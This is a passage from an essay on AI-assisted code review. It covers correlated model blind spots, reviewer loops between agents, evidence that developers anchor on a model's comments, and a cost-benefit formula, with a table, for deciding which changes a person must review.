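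The log also doesn't show what a second review by Claude would have found, which is the comparison that matters most. Any second review catches some things the first one missed. In Song's experiment with planted defects, two sessions of Claude found more than one did, although Claude and GPT-5.4 together found more still. The log doesn't show how many serious bugs Claude would find in code that Codex had passed, either.

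paddo's tests on repeated runs are more relevant to blind spots. He had models redo real changes from a company's codebase and ran the original fix's tests on the results. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs at each of four effort settings, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. These failures are too consistent to be bad luck. But paddo picked the examples, and they show what models get wrong when they write code, which may differ from what they overlook in review. On another change, no model from any company passed.

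The objection is strongest for the votes. In Kohli's test, nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones, and judges from a single family are unlikely to do better. The objection is weaker for the process as a whole, because the tests, the gradual release and the human approvals don't depend on Claude noticing a fault while reading. These safeguards aren't fully independent of Claude, though, since it probably writes many of the tests.

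The Claude Code team does not appear to have answered the objection publicly. Osmani (2026), one of the account's three authors, wrote in *Agentic Code Review* in June that he had Claude Code or Codex, which runs a competitor's model, sort incoming pull requests on his own projects. The `/ship` command can also read comments from other review programs, which it treats as claims to check against the code. A team that uses it can therefore add an outside reviewer without letting that reviewer change the code.

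### Agents that keep each other busy

One pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. paddo had no such limit, and in his largest pull request each round found more refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

Such a loop can continue even when the code is correct. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote code for tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised issues on 8 of 15 solutions that were already correct. If a reviewer flagged correct code at that rate in every round, independently of earlier rounds, about 15% of correct changes would still not have a clean review after three rounds.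 Each unnecessary fix can also break something. This happened rarely in Imbue's test, and review and repair together did not significantly change the average score.

Some review loops occur because the reviewer looks too far beyond the change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team found its reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change. Faults in older code can be worth finding. In TrueNAS, a storage system, Anthropic's reviewer found that existing code next to a change was silently erasing stored encryption keys from a cache every time the system synchronised. But someone making a small change shouldn't have to fix everything around it before merging, so a team might do better to file old faults separately.

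### How people use a model's review

Many teams still have a person read the change after the checking model has reviewed it. Whether that person catches what the model missed depends on how they read, and two studies from late 2024 give reasons to doubt that they will. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites both as warnings against trusting model reviews too much.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. They had only the code for some reviews, the code and a review by GPT-4 for others, and the code and a review that pointed out every planted issue for the rest. The researchers had written these complete reviews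 themselves but presented them as a model's work.

The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. With its help, they found more minor issues than they did alone, but they did not find additional severe ones. They saved no time, even with the perfect review, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews.

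Developers working alone commented on widely different parts of a program, while those who started from a model's review mostly stayed with the lines it had flagged. Suppose a checker finds 70 of 100 defects, and a person who reads the whole change would find half of any set of defects. That person would find 15 of the 30 defects the checker missed. If they read only the flagged lines, they would find none of the 30, and human approval would leave recall at 70%.

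The experiment may underestimate the help a person would get today. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current checker would find more of the severe faults. The programs had at most 528 lines, so a person could read a whole program without help. The researchers classified only about 14 of the 48 planted issues as affecting what a program does, which left little room to show a difference in severe issues. How people divide their attention has probably changed less than the models have.

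Reading the code before the model's comments is an obvious precaution, but developers may not want to do it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, compared a tool that presented its review at the start with one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred getting the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

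In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied a review tool built on GPT-4 and used daily at Beko, a home appliance maker. They examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of which the tool had reviewed. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change, well above the roughly 50% that Trębacz and colleagues reported for OpenAI's checker. But a resolved comment isn't necessarily correct, and developers also complained of faulty reviews, irrelevant comments and unnecessary corrections. Most survey respondents saw only a minor improvement in the code.

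The average time from opening to closing a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes (42%). These figures compare earlier pull requests with later ones, and the trend differed between projects, so other changes at the company could be responsible. During the study, Beko also began requiring pull request authors to record what they had done about each comment, which takes time whether or not the comments are useful. A pull request can also stay open longer without anyone spending more time working on it. The result is still a reason to measure delays, because a checker that gives a verdict within minutes can slow down the later steps.

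Reviewers may also become less careful as the number of changes grows. Buenahora (2026), in *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, cites a study in which reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests at first and 36.8% after they had seen more AI-written ones. By then, they also left 22% fewer comments on the code, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. Better code could explain the higher approval rate and the drop in comments, but not the longer wait, which suggests that the reviewers had too much to read. Buenahora writes for a software vendor's blog, and the summary of the study is too short to show how it separated these explanations.

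Osmani points out that programmers used to learn how a system fits together as a side effect of reviewing each other's code. They lose this too when they stop reading the code. According to InfoQ, nobody on the Claude Code team now has a complete mental model of the codebase. That may be acceptable while agents can explain and repair the code, but it becomes a problem when a change needs human judgement, because the person who has to decide may no longer know the code well enough.

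### Deciding which changes a person must read

Since people can't read everything carefully, they should focus on the code where a mistake would do the most harm. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which draws on work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, calls this trust calibration. Models write routine and doubtful lines with the same apparent confidence, so the reader needs some other sign of which parts are risky. The CRBugBench researchers similarly conclude from their results that merging without a person involved is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

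A team can write such a policy in a file. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes one that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. A rule that requires two people normally counts the author as one, so only one other person has to look at the change. A rule that lets Claude approve a change doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has checked. Claude's approval can also meet a GitHub requirement for one approval.

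To decide what the rules should be, a team can compare the cost of reading with the loss it prevents. A person should read a change if

$$q\,h\,L > C$$

where *q* is the chance that the change still has a defect after all the automatic checks, *h* is the chance that the reader would catch it, *L* is the loss if the defect ships and *C* is the cost of reading. Dividing both sides by *hL* shows how reliable the automatic checks must be before reading stops being worthwhile.

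The table applies this to invented figures, measured in minutes of work. It assumes that a reader catches half of the remaining defects and that 1.6% of the changes the checker approves are defective, as in the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary changes.

| Change | Cost of reading | Loss from a defect | Average loss prevented by reading | Reading pays if the defective share is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
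| Documentation | 5 | 10 | 0.08 | never pays |
| Parser for the company's own files | 30 | 2,000 | 16 | 3% |
| Parser for files from strangers | 30 | 20,000 | 160 | 0.3% |
| Payment code | 60 | 100,000 | 800 | 0.12% |

Ordinary documentation needs no reviewer other than its author. If a sentence is wrong, a reader loses a few minutes and somebody corrects it. But a person should review text that people or agents act on without thinking. A wrong command in a guide to restoring backups can destroy data. A file such as CLAUDE.md looks like documentation, but it instructs agents, so one bad line can affect every later change. The rule for when a person reviews a file therefore has to depend on what the file does, not on its type.

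Whether a person needs to review a change to a parser, which turns text or files into structured data, depends on where its input comes from and how well the team has tested it. If the parser reads only the company's own settings files, and the old and new versions give the same results on thousands of them, the automatic checks are probably enough. A feature flag would reduce the possible loss further. If the parser reads files that strangers upload, a defect may let an attacker in, so a person should read the change even after the same tests. The reviewer's time is best spent on the differences in output that the team has approved and on the kinds of input that the tests leave out, such as deliberately damaged files.

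The table also shows how much experience would justify dropping the human reader. By the 3/*n* estimate used earlier for random inputs, a team would need 100 earlier defect-free changes of the same kind for the internal parser, 1,000 for the parser that reads strangers' files and 2,500 for payment code. A change counts only if somebody examined it or it has been in use long enough for faults to appear. Few teams will have 2,500 such changes for payment code, and a new model or a redesign of the payment system would partly reset the count.

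Every change to payment code, however small, therefore needs a human reviewer. A second reviewer is usually worthwhile too. If the first catches half of the remaining defects, 0.8% of changes still have one, and a second who catches only 30% of those prevents an average loss of 240 minutes per change for an hour's work. Reverting the code doesn't bring back money that has already gone to the wrong customer. Both reviewers should read the diff before they open the checker's report, so that its comments don't influence where they look. For a refund, they should ask what happens if the payment company completes the request but its response never arrives, and they should ask for a test that simulates this.
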